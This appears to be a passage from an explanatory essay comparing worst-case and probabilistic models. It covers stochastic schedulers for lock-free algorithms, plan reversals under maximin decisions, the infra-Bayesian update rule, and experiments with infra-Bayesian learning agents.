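The plan also depends heavily on which possibilities the modeller lists. LaValle describes a robot that uses sonar to measure its distance from a wall. The error is usually small, but the sensor sometimes misses the echo and reports an infinite distance. If the model leaves out this failure, the robot may do worse than the calculated worst case. If the model includes it, the planner may have to treat the sensor as useless, because any reading could be wrong by any amount.

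Suppose one reading in 1,000 fails. If a robot takes 10,000 readings, about ten will violate the narrower model's assumptions, while using the wider model means discarding about 9,990 good readings. A probabilistic model can instead give the large errors a small probability. The modeller needs some evidence of how often they occur, but even a rough estimate may be enough to make the sensor useful.

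### A scheduler with odds

Computer scientists have tested whether worst-case models are too pessimistic about schedulers. Alistarh, Censor-Hillel and Shavit (2013) did this for lock-free algorithms in *Are Lock-Free Concurrent Algorithms Practically Wait-Free?* An algorithm is *lock-free* if some process always makes progress, and *wait-free* if every process does. Programmers want every operation to finish, but most commercial programs that avoid locks are only lock-free, because wait-free algorithms are harder to design and can be slower.

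In a typical lock-free algorithm, a process reads a shared value, calculates a new one, and tries to store it with an instruction called *compare-and-swap*. The instruction stores the new value only if the shared value hasn't changed since the process read it; otherwise, the process tries again. An attempt fails only because another process has succeeded, so the system makes progress. But a worst-case scheduler can let another process succeed just before each of one process's attempts to store a value, and that process then never finishes.

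Alistarh and colleagues replace this adversary with a *stochastic scheduler*, which gives every working process at least a fixed probability θ > 0 of taking the next step. The probabilities can change and may depend on what has happened so far. Suppose a lock-free algorithm always completes some operation within T steps. A process that takes T steps in a row must then complete its own operation, since no other process is running. In any stretch of T steps, a given working process takes them all with probability at least θᵀ, so every process eventually finishes with probability 1.

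The argument needs the limit T. Alistarh and colleagues construct a lock-free algorithm without one, in which processes wait longer and longer after failed attempts. The first process to succeed almost certainly keeps winning forever. Even with a limit, the argument only gives a bound of around (1/θ)ᵀ steps on the expected wait. If θ is 1/16 and T is 10, this is more than a trillion steps.

To get realistic waiting times, they assume a *uniform* scheduler, which is equally likely to pick any of the n processes at each step. One of their examples is a shared counter, where a failed attempt shows the process the current value. Right after a successful attempt, only the process that made it knows the current value, and the others are out of date. If i processes are out of date, the next step goes to one of them with probability i/n. That process fails but learns the value, which leaves i − 1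 out of date. Otherwise, a process with the current value takes the step and succeeds. The expected number of steps until the next success is therefore

Z(i) = 1 + (i/n) × Z(i − 1), with Z(0) = 1.

For 16 processes, Z(15) is about 4.7. A worst-case scheduler can raise this to 16 by giving each out-of-date process a turn first. The difference is larger for an individual process, which completes an operation about once every 75 steps under the uniform scheduler but may never complete one in the worst case.

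For large n, the average is about √(πn/2), which also appears in the birthday problem. Alistarh and colleagues prove a similar result for a broad class of lock-free algorithms. If an operation has q preparatory steps and each attempt takes s steps, the average number of steps between successes grows no faster than q + s√n, compared with q + sn in the worst case.

They also recorded real schedules on an Intel server, running a simple counter on 16 hardware threads (streams of instructions that a processor can run at the same time). Over 20-millisecond runs, each thread took about the same share of the steps, and after a step by one thread, every thread seemed about equally likely to go next. Recording the schedule could change it, because the delay from recording timestamps made threads less likely to take two steps in a row.

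In a second experiment, they measured the proportion of steps that completed an operation. With n threads, it fell roughly as 1/√n and stayed well above the worst-case prediction of 1/n. They had scaled the 1/√n curve to match the first measurement, so the experiment tests how quickly the rate falls but not its absolute level.

Alistarh and colleagues claim only that a uniform distribution is a reasonable approximation of schedulers' behaviour over long runs, not that schedulers are random at each step. They tested one kind of processor and used at most 20 threads to avoid delays between cores in different parts of the machine.

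Those delays matter. In *Unfair Scheduling Patterns in NUMA Architectures*, Ben-David, Scully and Blelloch recorded schedules on an Intel machine and an AMD machine, both with cores divided into groups, each with its own memory. On the Intel machine, the schedule was close to uniformly random when they used a single group, but neither random nor fair when they used all the groups. Cores far from the shared value often did better than nearby ones. In tests with compare-and-swap, some groups completed up to 12.5 times as many operations as others on the Intel machine, and up to 31 times as many on the AMD machine.

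The uniform model therefore suits a single group of cores on an Intel machine, which is close to what Alistarh and colleagues tested, but not several groups at once. They also make a weaker assumption, that every working process always has some fixed chance of going next. Even this is doubtful for the AMD machine, where cores mostly took turns, because a core that has just had its turn may have almost no chance of getting ten more steps in a row.

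Bender and colleagues use a more cautious model. In every time window of a fixed length, each process that is ready has a probability of at least 1/2 of taking a step, whatever happened before. Apart from that, an adversary can make some processes several times faster than others. Bender and colleagues object that purely random schedulers can't represent such differences in speed. They also point out that choosing one process at a time limits parallel work to around √P operations for P processes. Their model leaves out long interruptions, such as an operating system pausing one program to run another.

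They use this scheduler only to analyse speed, and they prove that their algorithms give correct results under every schedule. This division is sensible because an improbable schedule can still cause a wrong result but has little effect on average speed. The pragmatic claim therefore holds for correctness but not for performance. In a model without odds, a process may wait forever, which is true but doesn't help a programmer choose between algorithms.

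### Plans that reverse themselves

Choosing the option with the best worst case also causes a problem when someone makes decisions over time. They can choose the plan with the best guarantee and then abandon it after an observation, even though they had foreseen that observation and planned for it.

In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Alexander Appel, writing as Diffractor, describes a game in which you see the result of a fair coin toss, say "heads" or "tails", and receive a reward under one of two schemes. You have no probabilities for which scheme applies. Under COPY, you get 1 if your answer matches the coin and 0 otherwise. Under REVERSE HEADS, you get 0.5 after tails whatever you say, but after heads you get 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

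| Plan | Expected reward under COPY | Expected reward under REVERSE HEADS | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say what the coin shows | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Always say "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say the opposite | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

If you don't randomise, the best plan is always to say "tails". If the coin then lands heads, conditioning leaves both schemes in the set, because both gave this result probability 1/2. Saying "heads" now earns 1 under COPY and 0 under REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" earns 0 under COPY and 1 under REVERSE HEADS. The worst case is 0 for both answers, so you no longer have a reason to follow the plan.

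If saying "heads" always earns an extra 0.01, this indifference turns into a change of plan. "Always say tails" is still the best plan and guarantees 0.5. But once you see heads, the worst case is 0.01 for saying "heads" and 0 for saying "tails", so you switch to "heads". You are then following the plan of saying what the coin shows, which guarantees only about 0.26.

This happens because conditioning discards the reward you would have earned if the coin had landed tails. COPY is the worst scheme for "always say tails" both before and after the toss. Before the toss, the plan earns something even under COPY, because "tails" will be right half the time. Once you see heads, the worst case for saying "tails" falls to 0. Dilation can also cause a reversal, as it did for the doctor who learned a patient's address. A person with a single distribution avoids the problem, because the discarded part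 of the calculation is the same for every remaining option.

### How infra-Bayesianism changes the update

Kosoy and Appel developed *infra-Bayesianism* for agents that learn in a world too complicated for them to model fully. A Bayesian agent needs a hypothesis that describes its whole environment, but it may not be able to compute one. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe just one regularity, such as "every other bit is 0", and leave everything else open. It corresponds to the set of all distributions with that property. The agent then chooses the plan with the best worst case.

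To prevent reversals, the update keeps the expected reward from outcomes that didn't happen. It stores this reward in the offset b that accompanies each measure m in the set, as in the doctor's example. A measure here is a probability distribution multiplied by some scale factor. The value of each pair for a reward function f is m(f) + b, where m(f) is the sum of each outcome's reward times its measure. After an observation L, the update is

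m becomes m restricted to L, and b becomes b + m(reward outside L).

A final step rescales the whole set without changing how the options rank.

In the coin example, suppose you had planned to say "tails" if the coin landed tails. This contributed 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to your expected reward under COPY and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 under REVERSE HEADS. After seeing heads, you add these offsets to what each answer can still earn:

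| Answer after heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

These are the same guarantees as before the toss, so you follow the plan. If the set has only one member, the offset is the same for every answer and the rule reduces to ordinary conditioning. The update also preserves information about how well each member predicted the observation, because it doesn't rescale each measure separately.

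You could get the same result by choosing a complete plan at the start and sticking to it, but the offset lets you reconsider at each stage without losing the original guarantee. However, the updated set now depends on your rewards and on what you would have done if the coin had landed tails, so it no longer describes only the evidence. Elga's objection to planning applies here too. Two people who face the same remaining choice, with the same evidence about the coin, may have to act differently because of rewards they can no longer receive.

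### Results and criticisms

Most work on infra-Bayesianism is theoretical. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) studies repeated choices between options whose outcome probabilities are only partly specified, and proves bounds on how much an agent loses while learning. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) includes models that predict the result of only one recommended action in each situation and leave the results of all other actions open.

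*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (May 2026) presented the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent. In one experiment, the agent repeatedly chooses between two arms. One pays 1 with probability 0.3 and the other pays 1 with probability 0.7, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In a "risky" world, the better-paying arm also has a small chance of causing a loss of 1,000. The agent assigns probabilities to which arm is better but not to whether the world is risky, while the Bayesian agents it is compared with start with a prior for both.

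The table shows results for agents that always choose the arm that currently looks best. Regret is the expected loss compared with someone who knows everything about the world.

| Risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median total regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
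| 1% | Bayesian, prior 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a Bayesian with the right prior, and much better than one with a very wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret is 99 times that of the Bayesian, because it keeps avoiding an arm that is usually harmless.

The wrong prior in this comparison is extreme. The regret figures imply that the trapped arm causes a catastrophe on 1% of pulls, which lowers its expected reward by 10. If the world is risky with probability r, the better-paying arm is worth 0.7 − 10r per pull and the other is worth 0.3. A Bayesian who knows which arm is which should avoid the better-paying one whenever r is above 4%. With a prior of 10%, far from the true 99%, the Bayesian would still have chosen the safe arm.

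Another experiment has a similar limitation. One arm gives a reward with probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the other between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities can change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent picks the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. The Bayesian agents in the comparison can do worse, but they start out certain of one extreme case. A Bayesian with a uniform prior would also pick the second arm, as acknowledged in the paper.

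The researchers also tested Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor guesses the agent's choice in advance. A visible box contains $1, and a closed box contains $10 only if the predictor expected the agent to leave the visible one. Taking only the closed box is better if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time, and the agent chose correctly above and below this threshold. But the agent already knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so the test shows the benefit of evaluating whole policies, not of planning for the worst case.

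The implementation handles only small problems with finitely many outcomes, and the bounds on its total regret still grow in proportion to the number of steps. The theory is also hard to learn. Its developers now recommend Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* to beginners instead of their original introduction, partly because the original uses obsolete notation.

A more basic criticism is that most environments aren't adversarial. The new update makes worst-case plans consistent over time, but it doesn't make them less pessimistic. If the original set is too wide, the agent will consistently follow an overcautious plan.

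### When each model works better

Leaving out probabilities works best for proving that a system is correct, for building components whose future users are unknown, and for dealing with opponents who adapt. It can also suit a decision where a single failure would do far more harm than years of caution. But comparing worst cases can't help choose between options whose worst cases are equally bad.

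Probabilities work better for predicting average speed or cost over many runs, if the environment doesn't react to the system and the modeller has measurements from similar conditions. Similar conditions matter because an approximation that works in one setting can fail in another. For example, a uniform scheduler was a good approximation within one group of Intel cores but a poor one across several groups.

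A modeller who has only some of this evidence can often use a bound instead of a full distribution. If you know only that your friend's cheques clear at least once in 500 times, the cheque's expected value is at least 2 euros, so even a worst-case planner should take it over the cash. In the experiment with the trapped arm, a designer only needs to judge whether the chance of a risky world is above or below 4%.
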